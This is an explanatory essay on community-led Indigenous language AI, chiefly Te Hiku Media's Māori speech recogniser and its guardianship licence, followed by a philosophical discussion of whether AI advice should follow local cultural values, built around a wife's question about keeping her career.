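Te Hiku Media, a tribal radio station in Kaitāia, in the far north of New Zealand, wanted software to transcribe its archive of Māori broadcasts, which goes back to 1990. NVIDIA, a supplier of the station's technology, describes in *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language* how staff first explained the plan to elders, who supported it and came in to record phrases. The station then appealed to the wider public. In ten days, more than 2,500 people signed up and read over 200,000 phrases, or about 300 hours of speech. Mahelona and Jones (2020), in *Indigenous ASR*, say the recordings enabled the station to build the first speech recogniser for Māori.

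An earlier campaign shows why control of the technology mattered. In 2017 the Māori Language Commission, Vodafone and Google gathered more than 67,000 place names for an app that would teach people to pronounce them. Waatea News (2022) reports that Google eventually told its partners it could not deliver the app because its voice platform could not recognise Māori. The public had taken part enthusiastically, but the project's success depended on Google.

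Leoni, Steven and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies*, report that the recogniser's word error rate fell from 27 to 10 per cent as its training data grew from about 400 hours to 5,000 and its design improved. This rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. Cleary (2024), in *Future-proofing te reo with data science*, gives the recogniser's accuracy as 92 per cent and cites *Time* magazine's report that it outperformed similar attempts by major technology companies.

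The station's staff once held back a new version of the speech recogniser even though it had a lower error rate than the version it was meant to replace. Engineers had largely fixed a fault that made the recogniser lose text whenever a second speaker started talking. But the two or three language specialists who read the output of each new version noticed a new fault. Many native speakers in the far north pronounce "wh" as "h", so *whakarongo* ("to listen") sounds like *hakarongo*, though the spelling stays the same. Earlier versions had handled this, but the new one sometimes wrote *whakamua* ("forward") as *haka mua*, which is gibberish.

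The specialists would not approve the release. The team suspected that 930 hours of added English recordings had caused the model to write every "h" sound as an "h". The team fixed this by adding about 90 hours of speech from around the country and more than 500 hours of artificial recordings that switched between languages. The same version confused two small words, *ko* and *kua*, but the specialists would have accepted that error because either word was grammatical.

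Te Hiku did not release the faulty version because it treated the local dialect as something that no gain in accuracy elsewhere could outweigh. A developer who only wanted the lowest average error would have released it. Metz's argument about dignity led to a similar rule against deliberate killing. The community's values therefore changed how Te Hiku made its decision, although the model still learned by reducing its errors.

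Te Hiku also changed the usual terms for data. Its licence is named after *kaitiakitanga*, a Māori idea of guardianship. *Te Reo Irirangi o Te Hiku o Te Ika*, an article about the station, traces the term to a word meaning "to care for, guard". Under Te Hiku Media's *Kaitiakitanga License* for its transcription tool, whoever submits a recording remains its guardian and decides whether others may use it, following the customs attached to that material. The station may use the public's recorded phrases only for the benefit of Māori people.

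This idea of autonomy differs from the one behind an "I agree" button. Each reader chose whether to take part, but the licence limits what anybody may do with the combined recordings, to protect people who didn't record anything. The Indian borrowers' contacts had no such protection when lenders took their numbers with only the borrower's consent.

### Abundant Intelligences

The Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence group held workshops in 2019 and published a position paper in 2020. Its successor, Abundant Intelligences, challenges the theory of the agent directly. In *Abundant intelligences*, Lewis, Whaanga and Yolgörmez (2024) object to a well-known definition of intelligence by the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter: an agent's general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They say the definition makes intelligence the property of one self-contained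 individual and overlooks the relationships that individual is born into. They also think engineers wrongly assume that a user is a single person who puts her own well-being first.

They base their case partly on the fact that Legg and Hutter drew on a 1994 statement by the psychologist Linda Gottfredson, which also ranked racial groups by average IQ. The ranking is a good reason to distrust Gottfredson's statement, but Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence does not rank anyone by race, and its origin does not show that it fits Indigenous societies badly.

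The stronger test is whether a relational approach would produce a different machine. Abundant Intelligences works through local groups called pods, which bring Indigenous knowledge holders together with scientists and artists. Each pod follows six overlapping phases:

1. Understand: listen to community members and learn how their practices carry knowledge.
2. Imagine: hold workshops on what the community would want from AI.
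3. Formalise: turn the main concepts and relationships into something a computer can process, within limits the community sets.
4. Develop: build the datasets and models.
5. Implement: test prototypes with knowledge holders and revise them.
6. Integrate: fit the technology into the community's existing practices.

The Hawaiian pod is designing a tool to advise people on managing land. It is meant to combine soil science with the history of the landscape preserved in Hawaiian cultural practices, and to support a reciprocal relationship between people and soil. Suppose one way of farming yields ten tonnes a year but exhausts the ground, while another yields eight and keeps it healthy. The Hawaiian tool should recommend the second, whereas a tool that scored only the harvest would recommend the first. That would be an improvement, but a conventional engineer could achieve it without a new theory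 of rationality, by adding soil health to the score.

Lewis and colleagues propose systems of several agents whose goals come from consensus and from observing how others behave, instead of from a designer who fixes them in advance. Such a system would at least not rely on the assumption that somebody can write down the right goal before the agents interact.

Neither system has a published result yet. Abundant Intelligences lists 48 researchers, 13 universities and research institutes, and eight community organisations. Indigenous researchers lead the programme and make up most of its team. It plans to focus on technical problems in the last two of its six years. Its data rules are the CARE principles and OCAP, a Canadian First Nations standard for ownership, control, access and possession.

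### Procedures that other developers could follow

The Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE principles in 2019. The letters stand for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. If a university wanted to train a model on recordings of a people's songs, they would require roughly the following:

- Collective benefit: the people gain something from the model, such as a teaching tool.
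- Authority to control: they decide who may use the songs and for what, and they can refuse.
- Responsibility: the university accounts for how it uses the songs and helps the community build its own skills.
- Ethics: the community's values determine what counts as harm, including in later uses of the data.

Someone still has to turn these principles into rules. Te Hiku's licence puts the principle of authority to control into practice, though it is based on Māori custom.

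Elise Racine offers a fuller procedure for developers. An algorithmic impact assessment examines the likely effects of a system before anyone uses it. Racine, in *Reparative Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, adds the aim of repairing past injustice, and illustrates the method with an American company that wants to test a mental health chatbot in rural India. The company would:

1. Research the history of the area, the harm that similar technologies have done and who holds power there.
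2. Work out the possible harms with the people affected, offering them payment and mental health support.
3. Put the data under local control, for instance in a trust that the community runs.
4. Keep monitoring the chatbot, using measures of success that reflect local values.
5. Provide redress, such as scholarships, access to computing power and partnerships with local AI centres.

The second step could reveal that many women in these villages share a phone with the relatives they want to talk about, which the company's engineers might never have considered. But Racine does not say who could stop the test if the villagers rejected it. Unless the villagers can stop it themselves, they are only being consulted, even if they are well paid. Racine does not describe any trial of the method, and the fifth step would be expensive for a company, which currently has no obligation to pay for it.

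Tiribelli recommends Two-Eyed Seeing, an approach from the Mi'kmaq of eastern Canada that is more a way of combining judgements than a procedure. Tiribelli compares Ubuntu, Mapuche and Māori accounts of personhood with mainstream AI ethics, finds that mainstream AI ethics largely lacks their central relational values, and hopes that Two-Eyed Seeing can lead to a shared framework for governing AI. Tiribelli makes a philosophical case for the approach and does not report a trial of it.

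Te Hiku's reviews suggest how community-led design might work, although the station does not use the term. Engineers study the error rates and language specialists study the sentences, then the two groups meet to compare findings. A version can't be released until the language specialists are satisfied, which gives the groups a way to settle disagreements.

### Objections to community-led design

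Participation can amount to unpaid work. Eleven volunteers, often helped by friends or relatives, checked 707 translations for Masakhane in ten days, and companies can use the published results without paying the volunteers. Nekoto and colleagues can reply that members received training and credit in return. More than ten later published their own research at conference workshops, and 86.5 per cent of survey respondents said the community had helped them find mentors or collaborators. That is a fair exchange for someone who wants a career in research, but it is less obviously fair to a relative who was asked to check a few sentences, so Racine's payments and Rajab and colleagues' fees are worth trying.

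A few well-placed people may also end up speaking for everyone. Masakhane's members meet online, which leaves out many speakers of the languages they study. Te Hiku regards itself as responsible to five tribes, but two or three employees judge whether the Māori is good enough. The project aims partly to model how a native speaker sounds, for learners to aspire to, and young people who learned Māori at school might disagree about what good Māori sounds like. Te Hiku does collect speech from learners and from other regions, and its specialists know far more about the language than an engineer in California would. Still, local control only changes who can overrule people, and those people need a way to object, which none of the three projects describes in detail.

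Critics can also say that this way of working is slow and expensive. Te Hiku's specialists check recordings by hand before the engineers may use them. In 2019 the New Zealand government awarded the station $13 million for its language platform, Papa Reo, according to Scoop's *Te Hiku Media awarded $13 million for language platform*. SSHRC's *Indigenous-Led AI* puts the grant for Abundant Intelligences at more than $22 million, and few small communities could raise such sums.

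However, the cost per community may fall. The IBR's *Teaching the machines to speak* explains that Papa Reo is meant to let smaller Indigenous communities build their own tools. A separate project created a synthetic Māori voice from under eight hours of good recordings, while developers typically expect to need hundreds. Telkom University's *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026) reports that the researchers adapted free software that can run offline on a local machine. Community control does not always slow the work, either. Te Hiku collected its 300 hours of recordings in ten days because people trusted it with their voices.

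Dependence on foreign technology is harder to escape. Masakhane's members trained their first models on Google's computers, and Te Hiku moved from a design by Mozilla to one by NVIDIA. In 2026 the Masakhane Hub ran a funding programme, LINGUA Africa, with Microsoft, Google's charitable arm and the Gates Foundation. HapaKenya's *Masakhane launches LINGUA Africa to fund African language AI* (2026) reports grants of $50,000 to $250,000, with up to $400,000 in credit for Microsoft's and Google's cloud services. Microsoft's *LINGUA Africa Open Call* lists 26 winning projects, five of them led by organisations in the United States, France or the United Arab Emirates.

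African-focused language models are also often built on foreign ones. *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026) tested several such models, which other researchers had built on models from Google, Meta and Alibaba, and found that they did worse than the originals at language tutoring. The test was designed for English-speaking learners, so it may be a poor measure of how well the models serve people who already speak an African language.

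Aditi Pillai argues in Bot Populi's *From Pipe Dream to Pipelines* that a feminist approach to AI in the Global South must therefore extend to computing power, cloud services and even energy grids. A radio station cannot build all of that, but Te Hiku could replace Mozilla's design with NVIDIA's because it had kept control of its recordings and kept the people who understood them. A community that gives those up, as the public did with its 67,000 place names, has much less to bargain with when a supplier fails it.

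## How far should AI adapt to local values?

An AI adviser has good reason to adapt to a user's own circumstances and values, but much less reason to repeat what most people in the user's country believe. Large traditions contain dissent, as universalists rightly point out, so "local values" rarely support a single answer. But pluralists are also right that advice framed in another culture's concepts can miss what is troubling someone. People can agree on a rule while disagreeing about why it is right, but the rules they are likely to agree on won't settle an argument between spouses.

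### One woman's question and four policies

The newly married woman in Jeripity Venkata's audit is a useful test case. Her husband expects her to give up the career she spent several years building, and says that a wife who works "creates tension in the family". Both families support him. She wants to keep her job and asks the AI what to do.

A developer could choose between at least four policies for answering her:

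| Policy | What she might read |
|---|---|
| Give everyone the same advice | It is your career, and nobody else can make this decision for you. |
| Follow the national majority | Most families here expect a wife to put the household first, so it would be wise to agree. |
| Follow her stated values | You want to keep your career, so here is how to do it. |
| Set out options and costs | You could stay in the job, go part-time, ask for a trial year or stop. Here is what each might cost you. |

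An AI that gives the same advice everywhere treats a woman in Lagos and a woman in Leeds as having the same claim to a career, and relatives cannot change its answer by appealing to custom. But if their husbands throw them out, the woman in Leeds can probably rent a flat and find a lawyer, while the woman in Lagos may have nowhere to go because her own parents have sided with her husband. Advice that ignores this difference could leave her worse off than no advice.

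Even a neutral-sounding answer can contain an assumption about who decides. In an example from *Whispers of Many Shores* (2025), a model is asked whether being a housewife can be as fulfilling as having a career, and replies that it "depends on personal values, circumstances, and aspirations". This reply treats the question as one for the woman herself to decide, which her husband might dispute.

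The national majority's view can help her predict how her neighbours will react. But it gives her no new advice, because her husband and both families have already told her what people expect. She is asking because she disagrees. An AI that repeated the majority's view would support the stronger side against her and every other dissenter in the country.

A model that follows her stated values avoids this problem and can give two women of the same nationality different advice. Developers can already steer models this way. But she has stated only one value, and she may also want a peaceful home. She may also have limited her wishes to what her family allows, as some theorists of relational autonomy would point out. Her husband can use the same chatbot, too. If he states his own values and asks how to persuade her to resign, a model that simply served each user would coach both of them.

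Setting out her options and their consequences gives her information she may lack, such as whether her employer offers unpaid leave or what the law says about her savings. It also suits many societies, because the same method can be used with different local facts. However, as with a model that presents every reasonable view, somebody has to decide what to include, such as whether leaving the marriage is one of the options. Listing consequences also biases the advice towards giving in. The more harshly her in-laws threaten her, the worse keeping the job looks, so the advice would favour a cruel family more than a kind one.

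A sensible adviser would therefore combine two of these policies. It would start from her stated wishes, ask whether she is safe, and then go through the options, while making clear that a threat does not make her family right. It would mention the majority's view as a fact about her surroundings. This approach is not neutral either, because it assumes her wishes count even when both families oppose them.

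### The case for common standards

Universalists hold that some moral standards apply to everyone, while relativists hold that a standard is valid only within the culture that accepts it. In the 1990s Lee Kuan Yew, the former prime minister of Singapore, and several Asian governments used a political version of relativism, arguing that Western ideas of human rights suited Asia badly because Asian values put order and discipline before individual freedom.

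The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen (1997), in *Human Rights and Asian Values*, replied that about 60 per cent of humanity lives in Asia and that no set of values distinguishes all these people from everyone else. Confucius, who is usually cited in support of obedience, advised a man serving a prince to tell the prince the truth even if it offended him. He also thought a son should cover up for a father who had stolen a sheep. Loyalty to family and obedience to the state can therefore conflict, and an appeal to Confucian values does not settle which should take priority.

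Sen distinguishes valuing freedom from believing that everybody should have it. Aristotle valued freedom but excluded women and slaves. In India, his contemporary Kautilya wanted heavy penalties for anyone who forced upper-class people into servitude, but accepted that existing slaves would remain slaves. The emperor Ashoka, who ruled much of India in the third century BC, went further and demanded tolerance for all, including the tribal peoples of the forests. Even in the West, equal freedom for everyone is a fairly recent idea, so Europeans cannot claim it as an ancient tradition of their own.

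Sen's examples are less helpful to a wife than to a religious dissenter. In 1591–92, while the Inquisition was active in Europe, the Mughal emperor Akbar decreed that people could follow whatever religion they pleased. But he also ordered that a young Hindu woman who had left home for a Muslim lover be forcibly returned to her father's family. A modern Indian could use Akbar's reasoning about religion to defend a woman's choice of work, but Akbar would probably have sided with her family.

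Sen also points out that the people whose rights are in dispute are Asian, so the West's past wrongs don't justify denying them those rights. He was writing about governments, but his point also applies within a household. The woman disagrees with her husband and relatives, who are no more local than she is, so an AI that adopts "local values" still has to choose between local people.

The Ghanaian philosopher Kwasi Wiredu (2005), in *Reflections on Cultural Diversity*, separates universal morality from custom, which varies. For him, morality consists of rules that follow from the Golden Rule, roughly that you should not treat people in a way you would not accept if your positions were reversed. Slavery fails this test, but Wiredu thinks polygamy passes, because a Ghanaian man about to marry a second wife could sincerely accept being a wife whose husband did the same. On this view, the missionaries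 who called polygamy immoral were imposing their own custom.

If the husband applies the Golden Rule to his wife's career, the result depends on how much of her situation he has to imagine. If he pictures himself as a typical wife in his community, he may sincerely say that he would give up work. He will find that harder to say if he has to picture himself as this wife, who spent years building a career and wants to keep it. The Golden Rule is common to many cultures, but it does not specify which features of her situation he has to take on, and that is much of what the couple disagree about.

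In a separate talk, Wiredu argues that if an idea were true only by the standards of the culture that held it, people from different cultures could not discuss it, but they do. This is a good argument against the view that outsiders can never assess a custom, though it does not show that all cultures share an opinion about working wives.

Wong's *Cultural Differences as Excuses?* (2020) brings the debate to AI. Wong warns that people with bad intentions can use culture to escape ethical demands, by claiming either that the local culture lacks a value, such as privacy, or that it holds an opposing one, such as approval of state intervention. For instance, a company might claim that wives in a certain country don't expect privacy from their husbands, to save the expense of hiding their conversations. The women in South Asia who locked apps and deleted messages on shared phones show that such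 a claim could be false.

Wong still argues that a human rights approach to AI needs to take account of cultural values, partly because it may otherwise be hard to apply outside the West. Kriebitz, Corrigan and colleagues (2025), in *Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI*, treat cultural rights as part of human rights rather than as an exception to them. On that view, the woman has a right to her culture as well as a right to work, and her husband has no special authority to say what the culture requires.

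### What imported concepts can leave out

Gwagwa and Mollema (2024), in *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, describe two injustices that AI may cause in the Global South. One is cultural imposition, in which foreign systems and laws bring foreign values with them. They object to the way companies and governments impose Western values, but do not think the values are wrong in themselves. The other is hermeneutical injustice, the philosopher Miranda Fricker's term for people being unable to make an important part of their experience understood because shared concepts take no account of it. Fricker's best-known example is sexual harassment, which women found hard to complain about before it had a name.

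Suppose the woman's complaint is that her in-laws have broken an obligation. Wiredu says that in a communal society people owe their relatives a great deal, and their relatives owe them just as much. She may have nursed her mother-in-law through an illness and expected support for her career in return. If the chatbot rephrases her complaint as a need to "set boundaries", it replaces the one argument her in-laws would recognise with one that makes her sound selfish to them.

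Imported ideas can also help, as Fricker's example suggests. The women in it had no word for harassment even though they were living in their own society. A wife whose language has no ordinary term for what her husband is doing may find a foreign one liberating. Gwagwa and Mollema's argument therefore supports giving her more concepts to choose from rather than restricting her to local ones.

It is also risky to assume that a restrictive custom is traditional. Gwagwa and Mollema quote African scholars who fear that chatbots could impose new expectations on women, much as colonial rule eroded indigenous women's rights. A model that presented the housewife as a traditional African ideal might be repeating an idea that colonisers introduced.

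Gwagwa and Mollema draw on the philosopher Philip Pettit's idea that people can be dominated without knowing it when someone else arbitrarily restricts their choices. They apply it to technology companies and the countries that depend on them. The idea also applies to a husband who arbitrarily restricts his wife's choices, so anyone who objects when a company in California does this to a community should also object when a family does it to a woman.

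Wiredu shares some of the pluralists' worries, although he rejects relativism. He lists dozens of English concepts that do not translate straightforwardly into his own language, Akan, including "person", "individuality", "freedom" and "responsibility". He wants African philosophers to examine such concepts and keep, adapt or discard them, a process he calls conceptual decolonization. He expects Westerners to learn from this too. If an AI developer translated "Do you feel free to choose?" into Akan word for word, the translation might not mean the same thing.

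Jobin and colleagues found that people who share a principle can disagree about what it means. Mager, Eitenberger and colleagues (2025), in *Situated ethics*, link such differences to local circumstances and experience. They want communities to help design AI, but they also want to keep universal human rights as a defence against abuse in the name of culture.

Younas (2025) is more optimistic in *Toward a Cultural Co-Genesis of AI Ethics*. He looked at a database of more than 100 sets of AI principles and, like earlier reviewers, found much the same themes across regions. He thinks cultures are already creating a common ethics together, even though fairness may mean equity in Western rights-based ethics, social harmony in Confucian thought and divine justice in Islamic law.

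The woman's case shows that agreeing on a word may do little to settle what to do. Someone who understands fairness as equal rights would say that she should be as free to work as her husband, while someone who understands it as harmony could tell her to resign for the sake of peace. Both could sign the same principles, and a developer who had to write a reply to her would still not know what to put in it. Younas relies on his own reading of the database's keywords, which can show that documents raise the same topics but not that applying them would settle a dispute in the same way.

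### Agreeing on rules without agreeing on reasons

In *Conditions of an Unforced Consensus on Human Rights*, the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor (1996) proposed that societies could agree on norms of conduct while disagreeing about why they are right, an idea he took from John Rawls's "overlapping consensus". For example, most traditions could accept that a chatbot must not show a wife's messages to her husband. A liberal would cite her right to privacy, a follower of Wiredu would ask whether the husband would want her to read his messages, and a Confucian might say that spying destroys trust between spouses.

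Taylor also distinguishes the legal form of a right from the Western philosophy of the individual that usually comes with it, and thinks that a society might adopt one without the other. The legal form itself has consequences. A rule that nobody may force a wife to stop working binds her husband whatever she says, whereas a right to work gives her some control over it, including the power to enforce it and normally to give it up. Being able to give up the right helps her if she wants to trade her job for something she values more, but it also gives her family a reason to pressure her to do so. Taylor suspects that both the legal forms and the philosophy would have to change before everyone could accept them.

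This kind of consensus works best for setting limits on what an AI may do. It helps less with the woman's question, where the parties disagree about the outcome as well as the reasons.

Researchers have tried to automate the search for a compromise by having language models negotiate on behalf of different cultural regions (*A Game-Theoretic Negotiation Framework for Cross-Cultural Consensus in LLMs*, 2025). In one example, the English-speaking side began with "Respect Personal Autonomy" and the African-Islamic side with "Respect Family Decisions". After two rounds, the English-speaking side still put 67 per cent of its weight on its original position. The African-Islamic side put only 23 per cent on its own, having moved most of its weight to a new guideline about considering both cultural values and individual freedoms.

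This example shows why agreement between language models is poor evidence of a fair compromise. Models played both sides, and if such models lean towards individual choice to begin with, the one playing the African-Islamic side may have given way easily. The new guideline is also vague enough to support either answer to the woman. One example can't show, however, that such negotiations generally favour the West.

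### Coeckelbergh's three challenges

Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher at the University of Vienna, argues in *Three challenges for a global AI ethics* (2025) that cultural difference is only one of the obstacles to a shared ethics. Human rights are the usual starting point, but not everyone accepts individual rights or dignity as the foundation. People have used dignity both to defend and to oppose care robots for the elderly, so the concept may be too vague to guide anyone. Coeckelbergh prefers ethical pluralism, in which people from different cultures find common ground through continuing dialogue and then interpret it in their own ways. He draws on the American philosopher John Dewey, who saw ethics as a kind of experiment that is never finished.

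Coeckelbergh's second challenge is political, because nationalism and war destroy the openness that dialogue requires. If moral arguments fail, he suggests a more pragmatic route, based on Thomas Hobbes's argument that people accept a government to escape constant conflict. Even states that shared no values could agree on a minimal contract for AI, because they would all be worse off without one.

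Such a contract might cover weapons or cyberattacks, where states can hurt one another. It would probably not help the newly married woman, since no government needs a treaty to protect itself from another country's marriage customs. Some of the governments negotiating it might also agree with her husband. Dialogue between cultures has a similar weakness if only the most powerful members of each culture take part.

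Finally, Coeckelbergh objects that AI ethics is too centred on human beings and wants it to consider animals and ecosystems. He points to Māori views of nature, which led New Zealand to recognise the Whanganui River as a legal person. This extends relational thinking well beyond the family, but it also makes a global ethics harder to agree on by adding another point of disagreement.

### Proposals for the Global Digital Compact

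Gwagwa and Mollema wanted to build consensus into an institution. They wrote about the Global Digital Compact, a United Nations agreement on digital technology, while governments were still negotiating it, and proposed two principles for it:

- Recognitive consensus: governments first agree on which benefits and harms matter, and count those that people in the Global South identify as well as those that worry richer countries.
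- Procedural consensus: they then set common standards through an inclusive process, and leave each region room to adapt them.

The order matters because people writing a standard can only address harms they have recognised. If they had never heard of families sharing phones, they might require a chatbot to keep a record of every conversation so that the user could check it later. That record could be dangerous for the woman in this case. A better standard would require the developer to protect her from other people in her home, and let each region work out how.

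Gwagwa and Mollema wanted the United Nations to have binding powers, or at least strong influence, over these standards. Governments adopted the compact in September 2024, but it is not binding. It led to the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which give more countries a chance to say which harms matter, so there has been more progress on the first principle than on the second. As a fallback, Gwagwa and Mollema suggest that regions develop their own AI and rules for it.

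Their proposals also leave open who speaks for a region. A government that told the United Nations that its people value family unity might accurately report the majority's view while ignoring thousands of women who want to keep their jobs. Recognizing local values would help dissenters within each country only if their views were recognized too.

### What a population believes and what an adviser should say

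Wiredu accepts what he calls descriptive relativism, the observation that cultures think differently, but rejects the claim that whatever a culture accepts is therefore valid for it. The same distinction applies to AI advice. A survey can test whether most people in a place think a wife should stop working, but no survey result is enough to justify an AI telling a wife there that she should.

People also make more exceptions to their customs than a summary of those customs would suggest. *Whose Norms?* (2026) compared how people and language models judged everyday situations where a cultural norm conflicted with a personal preference. In several of them, people allowed the preference more often than the models did. Models tended to relax a norm when little was at stake or when both people involved shared the preference, and to enforce it when the situation involved respect, ritual or family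 obligation. So a model that knows the woman's nationality might hold her to a stricter version of the custom than her neighbours would.

People who ask for advice are not a random sample of the population. Imagine 1,000 newly married women whose husbands want them to stop working, of whom 700 agree with the custom and 300 do not. Those who agree have little reason to consult a chatbot, so perhaps 5 per cent of them do, compared with 40 per cent of those who disagree.

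| | Women | Ask the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Agree with the custom | 700 | 35 |
| Disagree with it | 300 | 120 |
| Total | 1,000 | 155 |

In this invented example, 77 per cent of the women who ask are dissenters, although dissenters make up only 30 per cent of the population. A model that told 70 per cent of the women who ask to stop working would match the survey, but it would give that advice to 84 of the 120 dissenters. A model that helped all 155 women do what they wanted would differ widely from the national average. So a gap between AI advice and survey answers is not a fault in itself, even when researchers measure it properly.

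A gap can still indicate a problem. The model may be wrong about divorce law or what happens to women who defy their in-laws. Or it may be urging the 35 women who agree with the custom to keep jobs they would rather leave. Researchers could find such faults by checking the model's factual claims and comparing the advice given to women with different wishes in the same country, but a national average would not reveal them.

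The majority has a stronger claim when a decision belongs to everyone. If a government wants to put an AI tutor in state schools, voters are entitled to a say in what it teaches about marriage, within limits that protect children whose families disagree. The woman's decision about her job is private. A good marriage counsellor in her city would know what most people there think and use that knowledge to help her prepare for the conversation with her husband, but would not let majority opinion decide whether she should resign.
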